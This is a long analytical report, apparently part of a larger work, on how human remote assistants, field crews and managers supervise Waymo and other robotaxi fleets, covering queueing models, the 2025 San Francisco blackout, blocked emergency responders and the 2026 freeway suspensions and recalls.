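The researchers could not determine from a single past day how many people to hire for future days, so they also used the Erlang B formula, which gives the share of requests that arrive when everyone is busy and are lost instead of joining a queue. Here, a lost request is a merge that nobody watches. They found that one team for all three counties would need fewer people than three separate teams, and that the benefit of pooling grew with the required reliability.

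These reliability estimates need checking. The formula requires the rate at which a supervisor completes tasks, but the paper defines it as the average time per task, which is the inverse. The error may be only in the text. It doesn't affect the peaks in the table, because they come from counting events in the simulation.

The study's five-second limit is optimistic for remote work. The researchers supported it with experiments on people inside vehicles and with a report that Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, answered 98% of remote assistance sessions within three seconds. But answering a session is quicker than understanding the scene, which often takes people who join remotely more than five seconds. The researchers left breaks and the time between tasks to future research.

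The study extends *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), which used queueing theory to analyse merging but did not use real traffic data. *FleetAgent* (2026) addresses which vehicle a person should help first. It uses compact messages from the vehicles to identify those likely to need an operator and to explain what they plan to do. This could shorten the wait for the vehicles that need help most urgently, but it would not add capacity when every vehicle needs help at once.

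### When one event affects every vehicle

Erlang B and Erlang C assume that one vehicle's request for help does not make another's more likely. The assumption is reasonable when one car encounters a badly parked van and another, across town, encounters a fallen branch. It fails in a blackout, flood or street festival, when many vehicles encounter the same problem within minutes.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied what happens when requests arrive in batches. They imagined a vehicle that sends many simulated versions of its near future to many people at once. But the mathematics applies to any simultaneous requests, and they suggest that rapid bursts of requests may have a similar effect.

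For a centre with enough people to answer everything immediately, the number of busy assistants varies around the load by an amount that depends on the size of the batches:

*variance = load × (batch size + 1) / 2*

At the same load of 50, an average of 50 assistants are busy whether requests arrive singly or in batches of 20. If requests arrive singly, the variance in the number of busy assistants is 50, so the standard deviation is about 7. If they arrive in batches of 20, the standard deviation is about 23. A centre with 70 assistants has 20 more than the average, which is nearly three standard deviations in the first case and less than one in the second. Daw and colleagues conclude that managers who treat batches as just a higher arrival rate will always hire too few people.

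In an extreme example from Goodall, every vehicle in the United States is driverless and needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours, and 19,072 remote operators working shifts could support them all. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, and if they all needed a remote driver at once, the whole country's operators could serve only about one in eight. The total of 19,072 is only an illustration, because real vehicles can need help far more often. Hickert and colleagues cite a report that Cruise's cars in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles.

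Shared causes also weaken the advantage of a large centre, because a company that staffs only for requests that coincide by chance becomes more vulnerable to a city-wide event as it grows. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a fleet of 20,000 vehicles would produce a load of 333, and about 385 assistants would keep waits as rare as 70 do for 3,000 vehicles. The company would employ about 470 at the February ratio, so it might see the difference as a saving. But a 16% rise in requests would overload a centre with 385 assistants, whereas the smaller centre could absorb a rise of nearly 40%.

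### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and officials advised people to stay at home. The fullest account of what Waymo's cars did is a response that Waymo (2026) filed on 30 January with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services.

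Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. Waymo designed its ADS to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the ADS also sends an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, and the car waits for the answer.

The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above usual and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or bring them in. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

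The filing counts 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported nearly 1,600 frozen Waymos, but the 829 cars stopped about twice each on average. In more than 96% of the stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, which numbered 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Waymo added that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that it had not reviewed each one to confirm that the car needed help.

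*Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post published three days after the blackout, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Spread evenly over the 11 hours, this is about 11 crossings a minute. A centre with 70 people should have managed that even if every crossing had needed a minute of an assistant's time, so the average rate does not explain the backlog. The crossings may have bunched together in the evening, each request may have taken much longer than a minute, or too few assistants may have held the right certificate. The count also leaves out cars that were still stuck at a signal. Waymo has not published the number of confirmation requests, the handling time or the longest wait, so outsiders cannot tell which of these mattered most.

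Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, suggested another possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, before Waymo had explained the event. He writes that companies in this industry often have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than their assistants can handle, and that this can cause delays to spiral. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant cannot free the car at the back of such a jam until somebody frees the car at the front. A system that treats each car separately may answer them in the wrong order, and each car still stuck can hold up traffic and lead to more requests.

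The backlog also affected Waymo's telephone hotline for first responders. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, testified that the city's 911 dispatch centre had called the hotline 31 times. The Voice of San Francisco reported that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests. This suggests that the two services shared staff or managers, which would mean that the city lost its way of reporting stuck cars when it most needed it. Stopped Waymos also delayed emergency crews that evening.

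Mayor Daniel Lurie called a Waymo chief executive and asked the company to remove its cars immediately. The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025) raises the possibility that Waymo took its cars off the streets because of that request. In its filing, Waymo attributes the suspension to conditions on the road and does not mention the call.

### An unusual event or a management failure

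Waymo described the blackout as a "novel challenge". It said the ADS recognised most dark signals correctly, but the outage was so large that the cars made many cautious requests in a short period. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once. He argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

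The two accounts are compatible, because Waymo explains why the requests surged and Koopman explains why the surge caused a traffic jam. Koopman has the better case on whether the company should have been ready. Waymo acknowledged in its blog post that its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment and that it was only now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Power cuts are also foreseeable. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre said that California "loses power all the time".

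His criticism of the timing is harder to assess. By Waymo's account, the cars had little trouble before 5 p.m., so the delay in suspending service was about an hour. The company told the city hearing that the utility had been too optimistic about when power would return, and that it had not cancelled trips at once because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. Suspending service would not have cleared the streets immediately, since each car still had to cross dark junctions or find somewhere to park. But in an overloaded queue every minute of delay adds to the backlog, and the lights had been failing since noon. Waymo could have stopped sending new cars into the area hours earlier without stranding any passengers.

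### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, which should let managers act before a long queue forms. The company can also mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said at the hearing that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). According to the county transportation authority, Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

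Marking the region is probably the most effective of these changes because it removes requests that people would otherwise have to answer. Hiring enough people for a rare surge would leave most of them idle for the rest of the year. But removing the confirmation request also removes a check against mistakes. During the blackout, police officers were directing traffic at some dark junctions, and a car that treated those as four-way stops could drive against an officer's signal. Waymo has not published how its cars perform at dark junctions without confirmation.

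A blackout setting doesn't help in other kinds of emergency either. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks, and Waymo cars again blocked junctions. This time the company had sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre and had a team ready to take manual control of stuck vehicles. The Star reports that several cars ran out of battery in the gridlock and took two hours to clear because tow trucks could not get through the traffic. At least part of the shortage that night was in roadside recovery, where more remote assistants would have made little difference. The workload of field crews also depends on the arrival rate and handling time of jobs, and the traffic that strands the cars slows the crews.

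A company can avoid part of the problem by keeping no more vehicles on the road than its staff can support, as Zoox does when its tacticians are too busy. This works when requests rise gradually, but in a sudden event the cars are already on the road, so the company has to limit their number beforehand. It could set the limit by estimating how many vehicles would need help at once in a plausible emergency and how long the last of them could safely wait. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city how long the company's disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

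## When a stopped vehicle is itself the danger

Stopping is the usual fallback for an ADS, so it matters how long a disabled car blocks the road. When the software cannot continue safely, it slows the car, pulls over if possible, stops, switches on the hazard lights and waits for help. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Stopping Fails* that a vehicle that moves less has fewer chances to hit something. If heavy rain degrades a sensor on a quiet street, parking the car removes most of the danger, and a remote assistant can take a minute to answer. But this works only if other road users can get around the car.

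### Where stopping adds risk

When a car stops in a fast lane, a following driver may hit it or swerve into someone else. Pulling over does not always help. Tandon and colleagues report that several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution during severe weather in Austin, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp, and limited other drivers' view of the road ahead.

A tram cannot steer around an obstacle, so one car on the rails can hold up a whole line. Local News Matters reported stopped trains and a stuck ambulance during the San Francisco blackout.

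California law forbids stopping within 15 feet of a fire station driveway. Jeanine Nicholson, then San Francisco's fire chief, Luttropp and colleagues reminded the state's utilities regulator of this in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The city's busiest fire engine answers about 9,100 calls a year, or roughly one an hour, so a car that blocks its exit for an hour will probably delay a call.

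A car can obstruct an emergency scene even while trying to leave. The Austin Chronicle reports that in October 2025 a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose, and was still stuck there after the hose had filled with pressurised water.

The shoulder of a freeway is usually a good place to stop, but not when other vehicles need it to get out. When a grass fire closed Interstate 280 south of San Francisco, police escorted some trapped drivers the wrong way back to an exit, according to the Mountain View Voice. A Waymo with one passenger had tried to drive along the shoulder, which other cars were using to leave, and had to reverse out of their way. A highway patrol officer then took over and steered it off the freeway, The Almanac reports. An ADS cannot choose a safe place to stop without knowing who else needs the space.

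### What happens after the stop

The car's software usually detects a problem first and alerts the company. California's regulator counts a stoppage only after 120 seconds, which leaves out a car that blocks an ambulance for 90 seconds. Waymo volunteered its stoppage count for the blackout but treats its routine figures as confidential.

Rider support then contacts anyone on board. Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their belts fastened, but lets them decide whether to get out. In a live lane, the rider must choose between staying in a car that another driver may hit and stepping into traffic. The rider can see the traffic, while the support worker is more likely to know whether the car is about to move.

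Either of them can call 911, and the dispatch centre decides whom to send. A 911 call normally goes to a centre near the caller, so remote staff in another state need a different way to reach the right one. It can take them time to find that centre and to describe a street they have seen only on a screen.

After a crash, the company also has to decide whether the car should move until the police arrive and take control of the scene. The lane stays blocked while the car waits, but a car that moves too early can make an injury much worse, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023.

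An officer can wave a human driver on, but if the ADS does not respond to the gesture, the officer has to contact the company. Nicholson and colleagues described a chain from the responder to customer service, to a remote adviser and then to field support, with time lost at every handover. They added that an officer directing traffic cannot safely leave the junction to discuss one car. In a review of sample incidents, both Waymo and Cruise also cited errors by their remote advisers.

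If the car still does not move, an officer may drive it away. The officer has authority over the road, but the company controls access to the car and must help switch off the ADS. An officer cannot drive Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi, which has no steering wheel. Police in four cities told PERF, a police research organisation, that vehicles and procedures differ between companies. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, wants a single standard because a firefighter on a four-minute response has no time to look up which company's car is in the way.

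A field crew is the last resort. Waymo has told riders that its roadside staff will reach them "within a few minutes". San Francisco's records from 2023 show robotaxi incidents that lasted from minutes to hours.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo with nobody inside was driving past a queue of cars at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and hurried into the road between two vehicles. The Waymo braked but hit her. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately.

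A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb north of the crash site, where it stayed until the police came. Eleven days earlier, an assistant in Novi had given the wrong answer about the Austin school bus.

Stopping in the lane was right at first, because the girl had fallen close to the car. Once she reached the kerb, the stationary car was mainly an obstacle, and moving it made sense. A northbound car would normally pull over to the east side, where she had gone, so the assistant first had to be sure that neither she nor any other child was in the way. A driver could have got out to check on her. The NTSB's investigation is still open, and it has not published how long the assistant took to call 911 or how long the car stood in the lane.

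### The Austin shooting

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in Austin's nightlife district. The Austin Chronicle covered an April council committee meeting where city officials described the emergency response. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* adds details from a bystander's video.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:58 a.m. | The first 911 call comes in |
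| About 2:06 a.m. | A Waymo attempting a U-turn stops across Nueces Street and blocks an ambulance |
| About 30 seconds into the video | A police officer arrives and scans a QR code on the car to contact Waymo |
| About 30 seconds later | The officer gets into the front seat |
| Nearly a minute after that | The officer has switched off the ADS, with Waymo's help, and driven the car into a garage |
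| Minutes later | Four or five more Waymos hold up ambulances at Sixth and Guadalupe |

The ambulance took another route. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes, and a spokesperson for the city's ambulance service told The Texas Tribune (2026) that it had no significant effect on patient care. The officer knew the procedure, the code worked and Waymo's staff answered. The handover worked about as well as anyone could expect, but it still took a police officer away from a mass shooting.

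The three-minute figure covers only the first car. A second blockage occurred at Sixth and Guadalupe, where firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances. Firefighters and police waved the Waymos on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after responders had contacted remote assistance. This blockage received less attention than the one on video, but it is stronger evidence of a problem because it involved more cars and probably lasted longer.

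William White, a police lieutenant, told the meeting that officers had noticed since July 2023 that driverless cars follow traffic signals more reliably than officers' directions. If the software treated the line of cars as ordinary traffic, nothing would have prompted it to request help. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis on 20 November 2026 to correct how they handle manually controlled junctions and closed freeway lanes.

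City staff also expected Waymo to keep its cars about 1,000 feet (300 metres) away from a major emergency scene. Waymo set up the exclusion zone late, and Roger Patterson, a commander in the ambulance service, called it "significantly smaller" than that. To keep the first car off Nueces Street, Waymo would have had to learn of the shooting and set up the zone within about eight minutes of the first 911 call.

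### A collection of stopping incidents

Tandon and colleagues include the Nueces Street blockage in a table of 11 incidents from 2022 to 2026. They collected the cases from news reports, San Francisco's submissions to the state regulator and a 2024 hearing in the California legislature, which supplied five. They classified each case by whether the automated system fell short in perception, planning or control, which roughly match the sense, plan and act stages of an ADS.

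Seven of the 11 cases have two labels. Control appears in seven cases, planning in six and perception in five. These totals are a poor guide to what engineers should fix first, because the researchers worked from short public accounts rather than vehicle logs. For example, they treat the Nueces Street stop as a fallback that failed, but the car was in the middle of a U-turn, and the software may have failed to complete it. In that case, better rules for choosing a stopping place would not have helped.

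Tandon and colleagues mainly propose letting people at the scene influence the car directly. One gesture-recognition system they cite correctly read nearly 97% of traffic controllers' signals, taking about 0.6 seconds each. It was tested under controlled conditions with a standard set of gestures, and smoke or bad weather could make it less accurate. They also want cars to follow spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb", after checking that the instructions are feasible, lawful and safe. For cases that still need remote help, they recommend clearer rules for interpreting guidance and faster links for remote driving.

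Gesture recognition would have helped most at Sixth and Guadalupe, where responders were already signalling and lost time contacting the company. But a prankster in a yellow vest could then direct a car into danger. The researchers therefore suggest, but do not test, software that estimates both what a gesture means and how likely the person is to have the authority to give the order.

Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their table is a small sample and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. They still hope it is representative, but that is unlikely because the cases were ones that attracted reporters or came up at a hearing. The table contains no stops that went well, so nobody can use it to calculate a failure rate. It also includes incidents other than robotaxi stops, such as a food delivery robot that blocked a fire engine and a car that drove away from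 police during a traffic stop.

### Riders who do not wake up

A car can need an emergency crew even after a trouble-free trip if the passenger does not get out. A remote worker talks to the passenger through the speakers and checks the cabin camera. If the passenger does not respond, company rules often require a call to 911. In Austin, dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack if the remote worker cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing.

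Austin had 99 emergency calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there, about one every three days, according to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Responders call these riders "sleepers", and only about 3% needed to go to hospital. Austin officials put the number in San Francisco at 250 in 2025, though San Francisco has not released a figure. Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* covered a 2023 letter in which San Francisco officials told the regulator about three similar cases in a couple of months. Cruise's staff had called 911 for unresponsive riders, and the responders found that they were only asleep.

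Calling 911 is still a defensible rule. About three of the 99 calls (3%) were for people who needed a hospital, and a remote worker cannot shake someone's shoulder to check whether they need help. The calls also help in emergencies such as a birth in a Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025. The car detected unusual activity in the cabin, and the remote assistant who checked on the rider called 911.

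But the present arrangement can be wasteful and slow. Los Angeles firefighters woke one rider, Ditto Kasendar, nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. He was only asleep, but an hour would have been far too long for someone whose heart had stopped. Companies could fit their vehicles with a sensor that detects breathing, call an ambulance at once if it finds none, and otherwise send their own field staff to wake the rider. The sensor would have to be very reliable, because mistaking a dying passenger for a sleeping one would be far worse than a wasted call.

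### Rare incidents or unpaid roadside assistance

Defenders of robotaxis can point out that serious incidents are rare and usually short. The Texas Tribune reports that Austin recorded two collisions involving a self-driving car in 2024, when its county had 15,872 crashes, but that comparison doesn't account for how few self-driving cars there were and leaves out cars that block the road without hitting anything. Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week* gives a figure that supports the defenders better, citing a Waymo spokesperson for 50,000 encounters a week in California alone. Waymo has not published how many of these go wrong, but if one in 1,000 did, emergency crews in the state would still have about 50 bad encounters a week.

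The available counts are incomplete. According to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026), the city of Austin received complaints about 172 Waymo incidents between July 2024 and the shooting, and classed about a third as safety issues. The city's count includes only what people report directly to it, and nobody independently verifies the reports. San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by August 2023.

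Some of the delays are long. Small (2026) reports in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* that Waymos in San Francisco left some people stuck behind them for more than three hours on 4 July 2026. Even a short delay can matter to a fire crew, because a fire can double in size in a minute.

In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), the agency often opens safety investigations into similar concerns but had not opened one into this problem by the following week.

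The fire and police services' second complaint is that their responders have to help clear stopped vehicles. Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's emergency management director, told the March 2026 hearing that responders had become Waymo's roadside assistance. Futurism reports that during the blackout, police had to help clear Waymos from at least four junctions by calling the company, calling a tow truck or moving the cars themselves. Waymo knew of only two cars that responders had moved by hand. Both accounts may be accurate, since Carroll also counted calls and tows.

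Bryant Walker Smith argues that local governments are subsidising the industry, and that a company has less incentive to solve a problem when somebody else deals with it. Cities benefit if robotaxis crash less often, and police also help human drivers whose cars break down. But a stranded driver can usually talk to an officer, steer the car while others push it, or wake a sleeping passenger. When there is no driver, the company's staff or the public have to do these jobs.

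Training responders also takes up public time. Waymo had trained more than 900 San Francisco police officers and firefighters by mid-2023, and has since created a free online course with the GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices. San Francisco officials complained in 2023 that each company required separate training and that the training did not address the problems crews were having.

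Austin's own ambulance service found that the best-known incident had no significant effect on patients, so the companies have the better case on the harm it caused. The emergency services have a stronger case on workload, because they can show that they are doing a company's work without showing that anyone died. The clearest example is the calls they answer about sleeping riders. If the rate per trip stays constant, both the blockages and these calls will grow with the fleet. New state rules put more of the burden on the companies. Texas requires them to have emergency response plans (EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026)), and California gives them 30 seconds to respond to emergency crews and two minutes to clear vehicles (Gadget Review's *California Cops Can Finally Ticket Driverless Cars*). Cities could measure the remaining workload by recording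 the hours their crews spend on each stopped car and each sleeping rider.

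## Deciding when and where the fleet may run

Remote assistants and field crews usually deal with a vehicle after it has run into a problem. Managers can prevent the problem, for example by closing a road to the whole fleet or pausing service in a city before a storm. They have minutes, days or weeks to decide, whereas a remote driver has a second or two. But their mistakes can affect more vehicles. A technician who misses a damaged sensor sends out one faulty car, while a manager who leaves a closed ramp open on the fleet's map puts at risk every car that takes that route.

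### From a warning to a restriction

Warnings of possible trouble come from outside the company through weather forecasts, road agencies' closure notices, event calendars and police calls. They also come from the fleet itself through crash alerts, riders' complaints and requests for remote assistance. Someone then has to decide whether a warning points to a local problem or a fault that every car shares. If the problem is serious, managers can reroute cars, close streets on the map, keep cars off a type of road, pause service in a city or hold back a software release. Someone must later decide that it is safe to lift the restriction.

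At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict driving immediately, while a Safety Board decides whether to recall the fleet. Because Waymo owns the vehicles, it can carry out a recall by reporting the defect to NHTSA and then changing the software or the conditions in which the cars may drive, without bringing any car into a workshop.

Public officials can also restrict where the fleet runs. California rules adopted in April 2026 let emergency officials send a company an electronic boundary, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

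Managers could stop service before anyone is hurt if requests for help pile up at one junction, waits for an assistant lengthen, or field crews fall behind. The clearest warning is two cars making the same mistake. If one car misreads a closure sign, others with the same software will probably misread it in the same way, whereas one human driver's misreading is little evidence that the next driver will misread it too.

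### The spring incursions

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following April its cars began driving into roadworks. The dates and counts come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo completed. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. The restriction applied to Phoenix, according to Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

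Road agencies had planned these closures in advance. If Waymo had been able to get the schedule, its staff could have closed the ramps on the map, and the cars would not have reached the signs they failed to recognise. The committee was therefore right to seek better information about closures. But the cars could still fail to recognise the signs at a closure missing from the map, and the same software was driving on freeways in other cities.

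On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the ADS had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had not recognised the construction zone, or both.

One passenger wrote that the car sped up among construction trucks and that police chased it. SFist (2026) reports that he also posted a video of a remote operator taking over the car before this happened. Waymo told Senator Markey that it has never used remote driving, so the operator may have been giving advice. The recall report attributes the incursions to software, but Waymo's remedy also included "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that enter a freeway construction zone. This suggests that remote assistants could not do enough to help a car already inside one.

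The committee met the next day and took the cars off freeways until engineers had found and dealt with the causes. This was a good decision because seven cars had made a similar mistake in one day, nobody yet knew why, and the service could continue on ordinary streets. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The extra week did not endanger road workers, because the cars were already off the freeways.

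### The evidence for going back

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates on 29 June. The new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public rides returned later, starting in Phoenix on 29 July. Riders had no freeway trips for ten weeks, although the cars were off freeways for only about five.

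Waymo may have used the weeks in between as a trial without public passengers, which would have been sensible. It has not published what the cars did in that time or what result would have made it postpone the return. Gizmodo quotes Waymo as saying it was resuming after software updates "designed to improve performance around freeway construction zones". That explanation describes what the updates were meant to do but includes no measure of whether they worked.

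A simple calculation gives an idea of how much evidence a company needs. Suppose a car wrongly enters a fraction *p* of the closures it meets. The probability that it passes *n* closures without a mistake is:

*P(no mistakes) = (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a car has a probability *p* of entering a closure each time it encounters one, the chance of no mistakes in *n* passes falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 10,000, a company therefore needs about 30,000 passes without a mistake.

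Waymo has said that its cars navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, and at that rate this would take three days. But that figure is not limited to freeways, and Waymo has not published how many freeway closures its cars meet. The calculation also assumes that each pass is an independent test, and 1,000 passes by the same row of cones reveal much less than 1,000 passes through different layouts. Simulations can add layouts, but engineers may leave out one that later causes trouble.

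The public evidence for resuming was therefore inadequate. Waymo may have had better internal evidence, but what happened in the autumn suggests it was not good enough either.

### October and November

Wilkins (2026), drawing on Waymo's later recall report, writes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. By then the cars had been back on freeways for more than three months, long enough for managers to believe that the June software had worked.

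The best-known of these incursions happened on 5 November, when three cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo updated its software that same day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones.

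On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles, barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued testing with specialists at the wheel. The ban became public only on 17 November.

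| When cars entered roadworks or closed lanes | Cars | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Freeway restrictions in Phoenix, after meetings that began on 20 April |
| 18 May | 7 | Freeway suspension in all markets on 19 May |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California ban and Waymo's wider suspension on 11 November |

Seven incursions in one day in May led to a suspension within a day, but eight over five weeks in the autumn did not. Incidents are easier to treat as one-offs when they are further apart. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

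The counts do not support that description. Thirteen cars drove into closed areas in 38 days in spring, and 11 did so in 40 days in autumn. The rate per mile may have fallen, because the fleet had grown and Waymo had added freeway rides in Austin, but the company has not published its freeway mileage. For people working in the closed areas, the number of cars that get in matters more than the rate per mile, and that number barely changed. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in either period.

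The DMV concluded that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the incursions had continued after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May. To resume them, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). This is a higher standard than completing a software update. The DMV has not announced a timeline or said how many successful passes would be enough.

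Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had not finished a remedy for this problem, so its cars are staying off freeways for now (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The other concerned junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the software update for this second problem on 6 November, 13 days before filing the recall.

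### Keeping cars away from floods

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The ADS detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to restrict the whole fleet at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. On 24 April its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

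Restricting the fleet first was reasonable, because engineers may need weeks to change and test the software. But under this interim remedy, a car that reaches deep water still behaves as it did before. The people who interpret forecasts, rather than the car, have to judge which roads are likely to flood and withdraw cars before the water rises. Flash floods leave them little time to do this.

A month later, Waymo cars ran into floodwater in Atlanta. One had to be recovered, and the company paused service there, as FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports. It also paused service in San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather. In Atlanta, either the interim limits did not cover the flooded streets or managers applied them too late. The limits may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many flooded roads they kept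 cars away from. Pausing service across a whole city is cruder, but nobody has to predict which streets will flood.

### Depots, maps and large events

Depot staff decide every day whether individual cars are fit to drive. Cameras and laser sensors work through small windows, where dirt or a scratch can hide a distant cone. An ADS can often detect a blocked sensor and pull over, but wiping it at the depot is safer than stopping in traffic. A sensor knocked out of line by a minor bump is harder to notice, because it may give a clear picture with objects in slightly the wrong places. Technicians therefore need to check the alignment as well as the glass. A manager who shortens inspections to get more cars out on a busy evening makes it more likely that some will go out with either fault.

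Map staff have to keep up with roadworks that start early, move or finish late. If they reopen a road on the map too soon, cars may drive into the works. Leaving it closed too long is a much less serious mistake, because the cars just take detours. It makes sense to close a road based on the schedule but to reopen it only after someone has confirmed that the crew has left.

Charging becomes a safety matter when cars cannot get back to a charger. Suppose a car has 10 kilowatt-hours left, and its computers, sensors and air conditioning use 2.5 kilowatts. It can stand in traffic for at most four hours, or less if it keeps creeping forward. That would be plenty on an ordinary evening, but several Waymos ran out of battery in the gridlock around San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026.

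Waymo had a recovery team ready on the night of the fireworks. Managers knew the date in advance, so they could also have kept cars out of the area nearest the waterfront, set pick-up points outside the crowd and required a higher battery charge before dispatch. These measures would have meant fewer or less convenient rides on a night when demand was high.

### Service targets and rules set in advance

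The same conflict affects larger decisions. In May, Waymo was aiming for one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, and in mid-November it was providing just over half that many. There is no public evidence that this target delayed the November suspension. Still, a manager who pauses a service can see the lost rides at once but may never learn whether the pause prevented a crash.

Waymo could argue that too much caution also leads to deaths. It says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, so a pause may push passengers into more dangerous cars. This is a serious argument against stopping the whole service for a minor fault, but a weaker one against suspending freeway driving, because the robotaxis can still carry passengers on other streets. The 82% figure is also an average over all driving, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave around road workers.

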